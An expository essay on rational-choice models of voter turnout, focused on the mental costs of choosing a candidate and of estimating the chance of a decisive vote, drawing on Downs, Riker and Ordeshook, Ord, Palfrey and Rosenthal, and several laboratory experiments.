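# The mental cost of deciding how to vote, and whether rational-choice models of turnout account for it

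## The calculus of voting and the effort it counts

Rational-choice theorists explain behavior by assuming that people compare the benefits of an action with its costs and act when the benefits are larger. Their account of turnout, the share of eligible people who vote, is called the calculus of voting. Most of the debate about it concerns why so many people vote at all. A less prominent part concerns the mental effort involved, which is also a cost. Before voting, a person has to choose among the candidates, and she may also consider whether one more vote is worth the trouble.

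The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a rational man treats voting like any other decision: "if the returns outweigh the costs, he votes; if not, he abstains". The political scientist Wolfinger (1992) quotes that sentence in *The rational citizen faces election day*, at the start of a long attack on the whole approach.

The returns depend on two quantities. One is the benefit, B, which Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, called the party differential: what a voter expects to gain from government if one party holds office, minus what she expects if the other does. Gains to other people count if she cares about them. But she enjoys the benefit of her party's victory whether or not she voted for it. Her own ballot makes a difference only if it changes who wins. The literature calls such a vote decisive, or "pivotal", and P is its probability. So the expected benefit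 of voting is P times B, and she votes if

PB > C

where C is the cost of voting. Downs argued mostly in words. The compact formula owes more to later writers, as Dowding, in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, points out.

Suppose a British voter would pay £10,000 to see her party win, and that voting takes half an hour, which she values at £5. Dowding cites an estimate for P of six in 100 million in a British general election, which the estimate's author thought generous. PB is then six hundredths of a penny, less than the £5 cost, so she should stay at home. For PB to exceed the cost, she would have to value her party's victory at more than about £83 million.

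Yet people vote in large numbers. In *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, Berry, Cox and Haile (2025) analysed voter files from contested US House races in 2016, 2018 and 2020 and found that about 70% of registered voters turned out. Political scientists call the mismatch between theory and turnout the paradox of voting, although Dowding quotes a critic who thought "the false theory of voting" a more honest name.

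Dowding sorts the replies by the term they alter. Some scholars set C at roughly zero. Some enlarge B by assuming that voters care about everyone else's welfare, and some argue that people overestimate P or ignore it. Others no longer try to explain how many people vote and claim only that turnout rises with P and B and falls with C. The reply with the most lasting effect on the formula adds a term to it.

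### The duty term

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, two political scientists, added D in a 1968 article. A person now votes if

PB + D > C

where D is the satisfaction she gets from voting whatever the result. It includes the satisfaction of complying with the ethic of voting and of affirming her allegiance to the political system or to a party. Downs had proposed something similar. Citizens value the act of voting, he thought, because democracy would collapse if nobody voted. But a citizen who stays at home enjoys the survival of democracy too, as Wolfinger notes, so it gives her no reason to go out. Riker and Ordeshook's satisfaction belongs to the voter alone, and she has it on the spot. If it is worth £6 to the British voter, she goes to the polls, and P hardly matters.

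*A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short retrospective on the article, says the original purpose was to show that people react logically to how competitive an election is. Adding D then raised the question of whether calling voters "rational" had become true by definition, since a large enough D can justify any vote. Later scholars complained, in a phrase Wolfinger repeats, that "most of the action is in the D term".

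Wolfinger also criticized how Riker and Ordeshook measured citizen duty. They used four survey statements, two of which concern whether a single vote makes any difference. One is roughly that so many other people vote in national elections that it hardly matters whether the respondent does. Someone who agrees may feel no duty to vote, but may just as well have correctly judged that P, the probability of one vote deciding the election, is very small.

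### What voting takes time for

Downs described the cost of voting as mainly time. Blais, Daoust and colleagues, in *What is the cost of voting?*, quote his list: a person needs time to register, to discover what parties are running, to deliberate, to go to the polls and to mark the ballot.

Deliberating is only one item in the list, but it takes a great deal of work. Downs wrote that to find B, a voter must examine everything the government does to see where the parties would act differently, discover how each difference would affect her, and add the effects up into one figure. Because the opposition has not been in office, she has to guess what it would have done there. Downs admitted that he had "glibly spoken" of voters doing these sums. He thought real voters go by the few areas where the parties differ enough to catch their attention, and stay indifferent until the total difference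 passes some threshold. So uncertainty can lower turnout through B as well as through C, because a voter who sees no difference worth noticing expects no benefit from one party winning rather than the other.

He was less consistent about how to count this effort. In a journal article of the same year, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) observed that even free information is costly, because taking it in requires time. He then left that time out of his analysis, reasoning that people pick up political news from friends and the car radio anyway, so it need not be assigned to any particular decision. His book does count the time. In a passage reproduced in an OpenStax textbook chapter, *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, the citizen leaves some of the free information unused, "since assimilating it takes time". Here the effort of thinking is enough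 to keep a person uninformed, even when the information is free and available without travel. Economists call the result rational ignorance: staying uninformed because learning costs more than one expects it to bring. On Dowding's reading, Downs saw ignorant voting as more of a problem than non-voting.

Sanders (1980), in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, complained that Downs's successors had lost most of his account of costs. When Riker and Ordeshook tested their formula on surveys from the presidential elections of 1952, 1956 and 1960, they treated costs as constant among people with a similar sense of duty, and then ignored those costs. They reasoned that people play down the costs of voting if they think it terribly important and play them up if they think it unimportant. Sanders replied that a cost of this kind has little or nothing to do with gathering and processing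 information, which Downs had stressed. It also leaves out registering and getting to the polls on a working day.

Her charge needs a correction, because Riker and Ordeshook did include "time spent on the voting decision" in their definition of cost, as a footnote in Wolfinger shows. They counted the mental effort in their theory but left it out of their test. They also included "deciding" in their list of the satisfactions that make up D, which Berry and colleagues quote. Some people presumably do enjoy making up their minds, but the formula then counts the same activity as a burden in C and a pleasure in D, without determining which is larger.

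Sanders restored C to the analysis, using much the same method that Riker and Ordeshook had used without it. She sorted 1,734 respondents to a 1972 election survey by their levels of B, P, D and C, and compared the turnout of groups that differed in only one of the four. The table gives the number of comparisons in which turnout moved in the expected direction and, for 1972, the average change in turnout from one level to the next.

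| Term | Riker and Ordeshook, 1952–1960 | Sanders, 1972 | Average change, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (benefit) | 18 of 18 | 34 of 36 | 11.8 points |
| D (duty) | 28 of 30 | 15 of 18 | 12.4 points |
| C (cost) | not measured | 30 of 36 | 9.4 points |
| P (chance of a decisive vote) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 1.7 points |

Cost predicted turnout about as well as duty did, and P hardly predicted it at all. But Sanders's measure of cost cannot isolate mental effort. She built it from each respondent's education, income, rural or non-rural residence, and whether they had lived in the community for less than six months. None of these measures how hard respondents found it to choose a candidate, and Sanders conceded that direct information on this would have been preferable.

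Education is an especially awkward stand-in for the effort of deciding. Sanders assumed that people with more schooling process political information more easily. Educated people do vote more, but Wolfinger observed that a cost-benefit argument could just as well predict the opposite, because their time is worth more, they are more likely to realise that one vote will not matter, and they see too much complexity in most policies to be able to decide.

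### Four costs

"Cost" now covers several things. The direct cost is the time and trouble of getting to the polls and casting a ballot. The information cost is the time and effort of learning about candidates and parties. The decision cost is the mental effort of using what one knows to choose a candidate. A voter may have read both manifestos and still have to weigh a tax cut against a new hospital. The assessment cost is the mental effort of deciding whether voting is worthwhile, including estimating P.

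Blais and colleagues treat information and decision costs as one, although they asked survey respondents how hard they find it to make up their minds about parties and leaders, which is closer to decision cost alone. They leave out registration because the state registers voters in the countries they studied.

Direct, information and decision costs can all go into C:

C = direct cost + information cost + decision cost

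If the British voter expects to spend two hours reading and another hour hesitating, then at £10 an hour her C rises from £5 to £35. She has to guess how much effort the decision will take before she makes it, and she needs a rough idea of B before she has worked it out. She can also avoid most of the effort by voting for her usual party without reading anything. Wolfinger thought this so common that information costs mattered less than registration. Much of the "mental furniture" behind people's votes, he wrote, such as ethnic resentment or religious commitment, is hardly information and hardly costly. The formula can still include these costs, but only measurement can show whether he was right that they are likely to be small.

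Assessment cost is different because it comes before the comparison of PB + D with C. To make that comparison, a person must first work out values for P and B, which the formula takes as given. She has spent that effort whether she then votes or stays at home, so it cannot affect which she chooses. Wolfinger makes the same point about registration in the United States, where a voter who registered years ago need not weigh that trouble against the benefits of the present election. Assessment cost can matter only one step earlier, when a person either starts the comparison or falls back on a default, which is whatever she does without thinking the matter through, such as voting from habit.

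In a passage that Dowding quotes, Downs has the voter work out the value of her vote by combining her own estimates of B and P. Yet Downs's list of what takes time in voting doesn't include estimating P, unless "to deliberate" is stretched to cover it. Estimating P accurately is hard, because in a presidential election an American would have to consider how close the race is in her state, the state's weight in the Electoral College and the national balance of electoral votes.

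She also seems to have little reason to do the calculation. At £10 an hour, one minute of thought costs the British voter about 17 pence, nearly 300 times the value of PB in her case. Dowding credits the political scientist John Aldrich with the general point that rational people will not bother to calculate the costs and benefits of voting if these are negligible. A little thought might still be worthwhile if she were unsure whether her sense of duty outweighed the cost of the trip to the polls, since those amounts run to pounds.

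Recent statistical work makes the effort of assessment even harder to identify. Berry and colleagues divide each person's cost of voting, net of any satisfaction she takes in voting, by her perceived chance of casting a decisive vote. They call the result her perceived effective cost, and she votes if her preference between the candidates is stronger than that. (For the British voter, leaving D aside, it is £5 divided by 0.00000006, or £83 million again.) They acknowledge that their data cannot separate the net cost from the perceived chance without further assumptions, so a high effective cost could reflect a long queue, a hard choice or a belief that voting is futile. Differences in state voting policy account for only a modest share of the costs they estimate. Mental effort could account for much of the rest, but this result is not evidence that it does.

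### Behaving as if one had calculated

Defenders of the calculus can reply that nobody has to do the sums. Downs wrote in the first chapter of *An Economic Theory of Democracy* that economists have nearly always treated decisions "as though they were made by rational minds", because they cannot forecast behaviour that follows no pattern. In his article he added that by "rational" he meant efficient, not calculating or unemotional. Riker and Ordeshook claimed only that citizens behave "as if they employed this calculus". Even Sanders, who wanted costs taken more seriously, thought it obvious that voters do not work through an equation. A woman who votes because she always has, or because her union asked her to, may make the same decision that the calculation would have produced. That would be enough for predicting turnout, and her assessment cost would be zero.

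This is a respectable defence, but it is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence. The usual evidence is that turnout changes in the direction the model predicts. Dowding reports a review in which 28 of 33 studies linked closer elections to higher turnout. Smaller electorates should also raise turnout, since each vote has a better chance of deciding the result, but only seven of 13 studies found this effect. Dowding accepts that P, B and C each have some influence on turnout, but it does not follow that people vote because the benefits exceed the costs. Parties also spend more in close races, so closeness may raise turnout partly through their campaigning, and a voter persuaded by a canvasser has not necessarily weighed the benefits and costs.

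To justify leaving mental effort out, defenders of the as-if model would also have to show that people who do not calculate have some easier way to reach the same answer as people who do. They would also need to find that two people with the same P, B, D and C are equally likely to vote even if one finds the assessment easy and the other finds it exhausting. If the second person more often stays at home without thinking, or more often votes from habit when a calculation would have kept her away, then the effort is changing behaviour and the as-if model wrongly predicts who votes. Two questions remain: whether including that effort in a model changes who is predicted to vote, and whether anyone has built a model that includes it for deciding whether to vote as well as for choosing a candidate.

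## What it takes to estimate the chance of a decisive vote

The British voter in the last section took her value of P from a published estimate. To work it out herself, she would have to picture how everyone else will vote and judge how likely they are to split evenly. The arithmetic is manageable, but the task is hard because P depends heavily on how she describes her uncertainty. Two sensible-sounding descriptions of the same close race can give values of P that differ by a factor of 10⁸⁷.

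### One race, three values of P

Suppose that a million other people are certain to vote, that there are two candidates, and that her candidate loses if the votes are level. Her vote then decides the election exactly when the other million split 500,000 to 500,000. (If a coin toss settled ties, she would win half of them without voting, and every P in this example would be half as large.)

She might begin by treating each of the others as the toss of a fair coin. P is then the share of all possible sequences of a million tosses that contain exactly 500,000 heads. Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, reduces the count to

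P ≈ √(2/(πN))

where N is the number of other voters. With N at a million, P is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. She values her party's victory at £10,000, so her vote is worth about £8, which is more than the £5 it costs her. She should vote.

Now let each of the others favour one particular candidate with probability 0.51. For any probability p, the formula becomes

P ≈ √(2/(πN)) × [4p(1 − p)]^(N/2)

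With p at 0.51, the term in square brackets is 0.9996. The formula raises this to the power of 500,000, which gives about 10⁻⁸⁷, and P falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. The leading candidate's expected total is 510,000 votes, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the total typically falls from the expected value) of only 500. A tie requires a total of 500,000, which is 20 standard deviations below the expected value.

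Or she might admit that she does not know p. She thinks her candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%. That range covers 100,000 possible vote totals, and one of them is a tie, so P is 1 in 100,000 and her vote is worth 10 pence.

| What she believes about the other million | P | Value of her vote if B is £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each favours her side with probability 0.5 | 0.0008 | £8 |
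| Each favours her side with probability 0.501 | 0.0001 | about £1 |
| Each favours her side with probability 0.505 | about 10⁻²⁵ | nothing |
| Each favours her side with probability 0.51 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | nothing |
| Any share from 45% to 55% is equally likely | 0.00001 | 10p |

The first four rows all assume that she knows p exactly, and this assumption produces the extreme values. If she knew that p was 0.51, she could predict the result to within about a tenth of a percentage point and would see no chance of a tie. But nobody knows p that precisely before an election. A pollster would need a random sample of about a million people, the entire electorate, to tell a p of 0.5 from a p of 0.501 with reasonable confidence.

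In the last row, P depends on the width of the range. If she widens it to 40–60%, P falls by half. If she narrows it to 48–52%, P rises to 1 in 40,000. If her width is off by a factor of two, P is too, which is an error she can tolerate. She still has to decide whether 50% belongs in the range, because a range of 51% to 55% would make P zero.

The statisticians Good and Mayer published the general rule in 1975. *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt 2012) reports that the chance of a tie is about f(½)/n, where n is the number of voters and f(½) is the density, or weight, that a person's beliefs about p put near one half. A belief spread evenly over ten percentage points has a density of 10, so with a million voters the chance is 1 in 100,000, as in the example. Myatt complains that later writers mostly forgot this result. Many kept treating P as vanishingly small because their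 models assumed a known p.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher 2011) compares three ways of estimating P. The first, which Usher calls person-by-person randomization, is the coin-toss model, in which the modeller chooses p. When p is exactly one half and voting costs $20, a selfish person should vote if her side's victory is worth at least about $50,000 to her. (Usher prints $32,000, but the formula gives the higher figure when a coin toss settles ties.) When p is 0.51, Usher remarks, even the income of the whole world would be too small a prize to justify voting.

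In the "common sense" model, shown in the last row of the table, the voter looks at past elections, notes how far results have ranged, and treats every result within that range as equally likely. With a million other voters and a range of 48% to 52%, Usher gets a P of 1 in 80,000, again with a coin toss for ties, so the victory would have to be worth $1.6 million. A person could do this calculation in her head. Usher objects that the model is "a black box generating numbers". The range's limits are arbitrary, past elections may be a poor guide to this one, and nothing in the model explains why results vary as much as they do.

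Usher's own explanation is nation-wide randomization. Each person puts a money value on a victory for the left party, negative if she prefers the right. A national shift in opinion then moves everyone's valuation up or down by the same amount, and nobody knows how large the shift is. In Usher's example there are 10,000 eligible voters, and the left party has between 4,500 and 6,000 supporters depending on the shift. That makes 1,500 equally likely outcomes, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,500 and P is 1 in 3,000. If voting costs $20, only people who value the result at more than $60,000 should vote. Turnout is 40%, made up of the people with the most extreme preferences.

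This model makes the voter's task easier in one respect, because she could ignore most of the campaign news. P depends on how wide the range of plausible results is, and hardly at all on who is ahead, provided either party could still win. In the coin-toss model, by contrast, a one-point change in the polls can alter P by dozens of orders of magnitude.

A voter's own opinion complicates the estimate because it is evidence about the national mood. If she is more enthusiastic about the left party than she was last year, perhaps everybody is, and she ought to revise her view of the race. Usher redraws the range of possible valuations so that no voter can learn about the national mood from her own, and points out that real voters could not tell a national shift from a personal one anyway. This is a reasonable way to keep the model simple, but it removes reasoning that a careful voter would have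 to do.

### A floor under P

In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Ord calculates the chance of a decisive vote from only two inputs, the number of voters (n) and the underdog's chance of winning (u). Ord assumes that the voter's beliefs about the result have a single peak, meaning that one vote share is the most likely and the likelihood of other shares falls or stays level as they get further from it.

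Take the case where the peak is on the favourite's side. The results in which the underdog wins then become more likely, or stay level, as they approach 50%. There are about n/2 of them and together they have probability u, so on average each has probability u divided by n/2. A tie is at the upper end of this slope, so it must be at least as likely as the average:

P ≥ 2u/n

If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning applies to the favourite's half of the results and gives a higher floor. P is at least 1/n in an even race, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1% chance. With a million voters, those floors are 1 in a million, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 50 million.

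The coin-toss model with p at 0.51 does not violate the bound, because it also puts the underdog's chance of winning at about 3 in 10⁸⁹. Putting P at 10⁻⁹⁰ therefore implies that the trailing candidate cannot win, which few people who call a race close believe. Ord mentions a philosopher whose version of the model put P at 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. He contrasts this with the Australian state of Victoria, where in 1985 control of the upper house came down to a single vote in one province, out of almost 2.5 million voters.

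The bound is not very informative about lopsided races. Gelman, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, welcomes Ord's proof but points out to a sceptical reader that the chance of a tie in California, where one party is far ahead, is much less than one over the number of voters. This is consistent with the formula because u is tiny there. The philosopher Zach Barnett gets a slightly stronger result by assuming that the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning and that at least half of any upsets would be by less than ten points. With a million voters, at least 5% of the probability then falls on 50,000 results just past the halfway mark, which puts P at 1 in a million or more. Liron and Enoch criticise Barnett's wider case for voting but do not dispute this step.

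For two-stage elections, such as Britain's, Ord applies the bound twice. If the underdog has a 25% chance in the voter's constituency and a 10% chance nationally, P is at least 0.1 divided by the number of voters, assuming constituencies of similar size. But the national figure must be the underdog's chance of winning nationally if the voter's own constituency is tied. This can be very different from the chance reported in newspapers, because a tie in a safe seat would probably mean that the whole country had swung.

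Ord's bound makes the chance of a decisive vote much easier to assess, since most people who follow an election have some idea of how likely an upset is, but it gives only a minimum. The British voter learns that in an even race with a million others her vote is worth at least 1p, but she can't decide to stay at home until she knows whether it is worth 1p or £8. The bound is enough to decide only for someone whose benefit is so large that even the lowest possible P justifies the trip, as it might be for a voter who counts the gains to everyone else.

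### When the other voters are deciding too

All these calculations take the number of other voters as fixed. But the others are also deciding whether to vote, and if they reason as she does, their turnout depends on P, just as P depends on their turnout. P is small if everybody votes, which gives each of them a reason to stay at home, but it is 1 if nobody votes, which gives each a reason to go. Downs called this problem a "maze of conjectural variation". Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, thought it a logical fallacy to model turnout by assuming that everyone votes and then proving that nobody should.

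Their game has two teams of voters, and everyone on a team wants the same candidate. All voters have the same cost of voting, know how many people are on each team, and feel no duty to vote. The voter now has to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing her own while the others keep theirs. A strategy can be to vote with a certain probability, as if by rolling a die.

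Estimating the chance of a decisive vote is hard work even in a tiny electorate. In one example, two teams have three voters each, a coin toss breaks ties, and the cost of voting is 20/81 of the value of winning, or about a quarter. In one equilibrium, everyone on the first team votes, and each member of the second team votes with probability 0.703. A second-team member's vote matters only if both teammates vote, in which case it turns a 3–2 defeat into a 3–3 tie, which is worth half a victory. The chance that both teammates vote is 0.703 squared, or 0.494, and half of that is 0.247. The cost is also 0.247, so the member is indifferent between voting and staying at home, and choosing at random is as good as either.

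Palfrey and Rosenthal found ten more equilibria for the same six people, and suspected that there were others. In one of the ten, everybody votes. In six more, two members of one team are certain to vote, the third stays at home, and each member of the opposing team votes with probability 0.29, so average turnout is 48%. A voter can't work out from the game which equilibrium the others have in mind, so she could solve every equation correctly and still not know P.

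With large electorates, they found only two kinds of equilibrium. In one, turnout is close to zero, and each of the few who vote has a fair chance of deciding the result. In the other, turnout is close to twice the minority's share of the electorate. If 60% of voters prefer one candidate and 40% the other, about 80% vote. Nearly all of the minority turn out, and enough of the majority stay at home to make the race close, which keeps P high enough to justify the cost of voting. The result was striking at the time because the model produced high turnout without a duty term.

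But it depends on everybody knowing the exact size of each team. Usher makes a related point about the coin-toss model. If exactly half a million people support each party and all of them vote, a tie is certain, although the chance p that a randomly chosen voter supports the left is still one half. With the same p, the chance of a tie, P, is 1 for a voter who knows the totals and 0.0008 for one who knows only the odds.

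Two years later, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, dropped the assumption that voters know each other's preferences and costs. Without it, the high-turnout equilibrium disappears, and in a large electorate the only people who vote are those whose net cost, C minus D, is negligible or negative. If that is right, a voter can ignore P and ask only whether she feels like voting. This rule is easy to follow, but showing that it is correct takes a good deal of game theory.

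It may also be wrong. Myatt objects that most such models draw each voter's preference independently from a known distribution, which again assumes that everyone knows p. In Myatt's example, voters are unsure how popular the candidates are. A region of 100,000 people has 75,000 eligible voters, who are 95% confident that the leader's support is between 57% and 62%. If each of them is willing to vote when the chance of changing the result is 1 in 2,500, more than half turn out. Turnout is approximately B/C divided by the product of the population and the width of the confidence interval. For a population of a million who all had the British voter's costs and benefits, this rule gives a turnout of about 4%.

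Myatt's model has a single equilibrium, so the voter no longer has to guess which one the others are playing. But it restores the step that Usher left out. The voter treats her own preference as evidence of how popular each candidate is, and she has to expect the underdog's supporters to turn out at a higher rate, just high enough to cancel the leader's advantage. No one could reasonably expect this of a person deciding whether to vote, though on the *as if* defence she doesn't have to do it.

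### How well people estimate P

The most direct test comes from Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008). They ran seven laboratory sessions, each with 20 University of Pittsburgh students split into two teams of ten, who played 20 rounds of a game very like Palfrey and Rosenthal's. To vote, a player bought a "token" for 18 cents, and everyone on the team with more tokens won a dollar. The instructions didn't mention elections, so that a sense of civic duty wouldn't affect players' choices. In four of the sessions, players also stated, before each decision, the probability that their own choice would be decisive. They earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy, under a rule that pays most on average to people who report their true beliefs.

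On average, players put P, their chance of being decisive, at 0.33, while the actual frequency was 0.149. The most common answers were 0 and 0.5, which look more like "no" and "I don't know" than the results of a calculation. Since winning was worth a dollar, players should have bought a token whenever they put P above 0.18. Only 52% of those who put it above 0.18 bought one, while 60% of those who put it below 0.18 did not. Beliefs still had some effect. Holding other things constant, the estimated probability of buying a token rose from 0.15 for a player who thought she could not be decisive to 0.34 for one who was certain she would be.

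This is clear evidence that people make errors, but it is weaker evidence that the task is difficult. Duffy and Tavits tried making the task simpler. Their original instructions listed eight situations in which a player would be decisive. A referee worried that such a long list might inflate the estimates, so they ran one session with a definition of two short clauses. The average estimate in that session was 0.32. The wording was apparently not the problem, although one session is limited evidence.

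Players had little reason to try harder, though. Under the scoring rule, someone who answered 0.33 when the correct answer was 0.149 lost, on average, about a third of a cent per round. Their imperfect voting didn't lose them money either, since they earned about as much as they would have in equilibrium and about 8% more than if everybody had acted strictly on their stated beliefs. Someone might answer 0.5 because they find the problem hard or because they see no point in thinking about it. To tell which, one would want to know how long they thought, or whether a larger prize for accuracy improved their answers.

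The gap between players' beliefs and the actual chance of a decisive vote narrowed somewhat with experience over the 20 rounds, and it had closed by the end of a session where decisive votes were very rare. But those players were in an electorate of 20 and saw the exact vote totals after every round. A voter in national elections might cast 15 ballots in her life without ever seeing a near tie.

In theory, members of the team that wins ties should also vote a little less than their opponents, but they voted more. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, similarly found in another laboratory experiment that people were more likely to vote the larger they expected their own side's advantage to be. Bad arithmetic does not easily explain this, because someone who merely miscalculated P would still be more willing to vote in a closer race. People may like to join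 a winning side, or they may not be thinking about P at all.

Outside the laboratory, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed some people polls with a close race in a forthcoming election and showed others polls with a less close one. People revised their beliefs but overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their turnout did not depend on how close they thought the race was. A much larger randomized trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between turnout and how close the polls showed the race to be.

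Here the information was free, and people could evidently read a poll, but they went wrong in turning it into the probability of a very close result. The width of the range matters at that step, and a single poll helps least there. Again, nobody measured whether they had tried. If turnout does not respond to perceived closeness, voters also have little use for a better estimate. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, report the opposite result and suggest that some earlier experiments may have confused changes in perceived closeness with the effect of a message's wording.

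### Imagining a tie

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, studied whether people can reason about the case in which their vote decides. Their experiment best separates difficulty from error, and it doesn't ask anyone for a probability. The details below are from the working paper, Esponda and Vespa (2012), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*.

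The experimenter draws a ball at random from a jar of ten, for example six red and four blue. The subject and two computers each vote Red or Blue, but only the computers see the ball. The subject wins $2 if the majority votes for the ball's colour. She knows that both computers vote Red if the ball is red, and that if it is blue, each votes Blue with a stated probability, such as 90%, and otherwise votes Red.

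She should always vote Blue, even though Red looks sensible with six red balls out of ten. Her vote changes the outcome only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. The argument requires no arithmetic and no guesses about what the other voters are thinking.

In a version where subjects received no feedback, 79% failed to vote this way even after many rounds. With detailed feedback after every round, 50% still failed. Esponda and Vespa then changed one feature by showing new subjects the computers' votes before they cast their own, so they could observe a disagreement instead of having to imagine it. Only 22% failed. Those who had succeeded then played the original version, and 79% of them failed.

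These last subjects had just shown that they could draw the inference, so their failure came from having to imagine the disagreement rather than from inability. The difference in stakes may explain some of the failure. Someone looking at a split vote has $2 riding on her answer, but in the original version, with six red balls and the 90% rule, a vote for Red costs only 14 cents on average, which some subjects may have judged not worth much thought. But a subject who worked out the rule once could have applied it in all 45 rounds and gained as much from it in either version, so the stakes are probably not the whole explanation.

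Esponda and Vespa's subjects had to decide which way to vote, and the size of P was irrelevant to that decision. But estimating P requires the same first step. The voter has to set aside what she expects to happen and consider an even split she has never seen. Some people do this better than one would expect from the 79%. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that a large share of subjects in jury-style voting games behaved as if they had reasoned correctly about being decisive, and continued to do so after several rule changes. They largely failed in one further variation, and Ward thinks this may be because the other players' strategies were counterintuitive.

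## When working out whether to vote is itself costly

Someone who finds it hard to imagine a tie does not have to try. She can vote because she usually votes, or stay at home because it is raining, and never work out whether either makes sense. Whether she is right to skip the thinking depends on what it would cost her and how much it would improve her decision. Let k be the assessment cost, expressed in money, and let

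v = PB + D − C

be the net value of voting. She should vote if v is positive, but she doesn't know v until she has thought about it, and thinking costs k.

### What the thinking is worth

If she doesn't think it through, the best she can do is act on the expected value of v, written E[v], which is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. If E[v] is positive, she votes and expects to gain that amount. Otherwise she stays at home and gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore max(E[v], 0), the larger of E[v] and zero.

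If she thinks first, she learns v and votes only when it is positive, so she can expect E[max(v, 0)]. The difference is what thinking is worth to her:

value of thinking = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

She should think if this comes to more than k.

The formula has a simpler form. Let G be the expected gain from voting, counting only the cases where v is positive, and let L be the expected loss, counting only the cases where v is negative. E[v] is then G − L, and E[max(v, 0)] is G. If G is larger than L, she would vote without thinking. Thinking can then save her a wasted trip, and its value is G − (G − L), or L. If L is larger, she would stay at home without thinking. Thinking can then keep her from missing a vote worth casting, and its value is G. The value of thinking is therefore the smaller of G and L.

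This is the standard formula for the value of information, applied to the calculus of voting. In an invented example, a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that voting would leave her $2 better off and a 40% chance that it would leave her $3 worse off, perhaps because she is unsure how long the queue will be and how guilty she would feel if she stayed home. G (0.6 × $2) and L (0.4 × $3) are both $1.20, so thinking is worth $1.20. If she values her time at $10 an hour, fifteen minutes of thought costs $2.50, and she would do better to decide by tossing a coin.

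With the same two amounts at stake, no other odds make thinking more valuable.

| Chance that voting is worth $2 | G | L | Without thinking, she | Value of thinking | Longest worthwhile thought at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1.90 | $0.15 | votes | $0.15 | under 1 minute |
| 80% | $1.60 | $0.60 | votes | $0.60 | 4 minutes |
| 60% | $1.20 | $1.20 | does either | $1.20 | 7 minutes |
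| 40% | $0.80 | $1.80 | stays at home | $0.80 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | $0.20 | $2.70 | stays at home | $0.20 | 1 minute |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that thinking always produces the right answer. If it does so only 80% of the time, its value at 60–40 odds falls from $1.20 to 72 cents, enough to justify about four minutes of thought.

### Why a better estimate of P is rarely worth having

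With B at £10,000, the published estimate of P gave the British voter a PB of 0.06 pence. Suppose she suspects that the true P could be anything up to ten times higher, which would put PB between zero and 0.6 pence. With a trip that costs £5, she should vote if her sense of duty is worth £6 and stay at home if it is worth £4, wherever PB falls in that range. In both cases a better estimate of P is worth nothing, because it cannot change what she does.

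The estimate could change her decision only if C exceeded D by less than 0.6 pence, and even then it could be worth at most 0.6 pence, or about two seconds of her time.

So a self-interested voter in a national election can decide by comparing D and C alone. She may be unsure about them too, but she can ask a neighbour about the queue and remember how she felt the last time she didn't vote. She doesn't need to estimate the chance of a tie, which is the hardest part of the assessment.

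PB is sometimes large enough to matter. By Ord's bound, P is at least 1 in 200 in an even race for a village council with 200 voters. If the council is about to approve a road past a voter's house, and the right result is worth £500 to her, PB is at least £2.50. P can also matter in a national election to a voter who counts the benefits to everyone else.

She does have to know that PB is negligible. Someone who believed P to be 1 in 1,000 would value her vote at £10 and go to the polls for that reason alone. But she can learn that PB is negligible once, without working it out again at every election.

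### Falling back on a habit

The formula assumes that a person who doesn't think still acts on her best guess, but many people may just do what they did last time. In *A Behavioral Model of Turnout*, for example, citizens learn by trial and error, repeating whatever they found satisfactory. The value of thinking then depends on the habit. Thinking is worth L to a habitual voter, even when L is larger than G, because she gets E[v] if she doesn't think. It is worth G to a habitual non-voter, who gets nothing if she doesn't think.

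Two people both face the 80% odds in the table, where G is $1.60 and L is 60 cents. One usually votes and the other usually doesn't. If k is $1, the usual non-voter thinks it over and votes 80% of the time, while the usual voter votes without thinking it over. If k is $2, neither thinks it over, so one votes and the other stays at home, even though they have the same beliefs about P, B, D and C. The *as if* defence has to rule out this case.

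A high assessment cost preserves habits, so it can raise or lower turnout. Suppose everyone in an electorate faces the 60–40 odds, and voting is worthwhile for 60% of them. If k is below $1.20, they all think about whether to vote, and turnout is 60%. If k is above $1.20, nobody does, and turnout equals the share of people who vote by habit. The effort of thinking therefore raises turnout by ten points if that share is 70% and lowers it by fifteen if it is 45%, whereas an increase in C could only have lowered it.

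The closest published model to this one is about shoppers and firms. Chaves (2015), in *Essays on Bounded Rationality*, gives each person a default that takes no mental effort, which might come from intuition, familiarity or someone else's suggestion. Finding the best option has a fixed mental cost, so a person looks for it only if it beats the default by more than that cost. In one example, the best basket of goods yields a utility of 0.5 and the cost of thinking is 0.125, so people look for the best basket if their default yields less than 0.375. If the cost doubles to 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.25, and more people stay with their defaults.

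Oddly, the shopper in the model has to compare her default with the best basket to decide whether to think, even though she is supposed to need thought to find the best basket. The formula for the value of thinking partly avoids this problem because it uses only what she believes before thinking.

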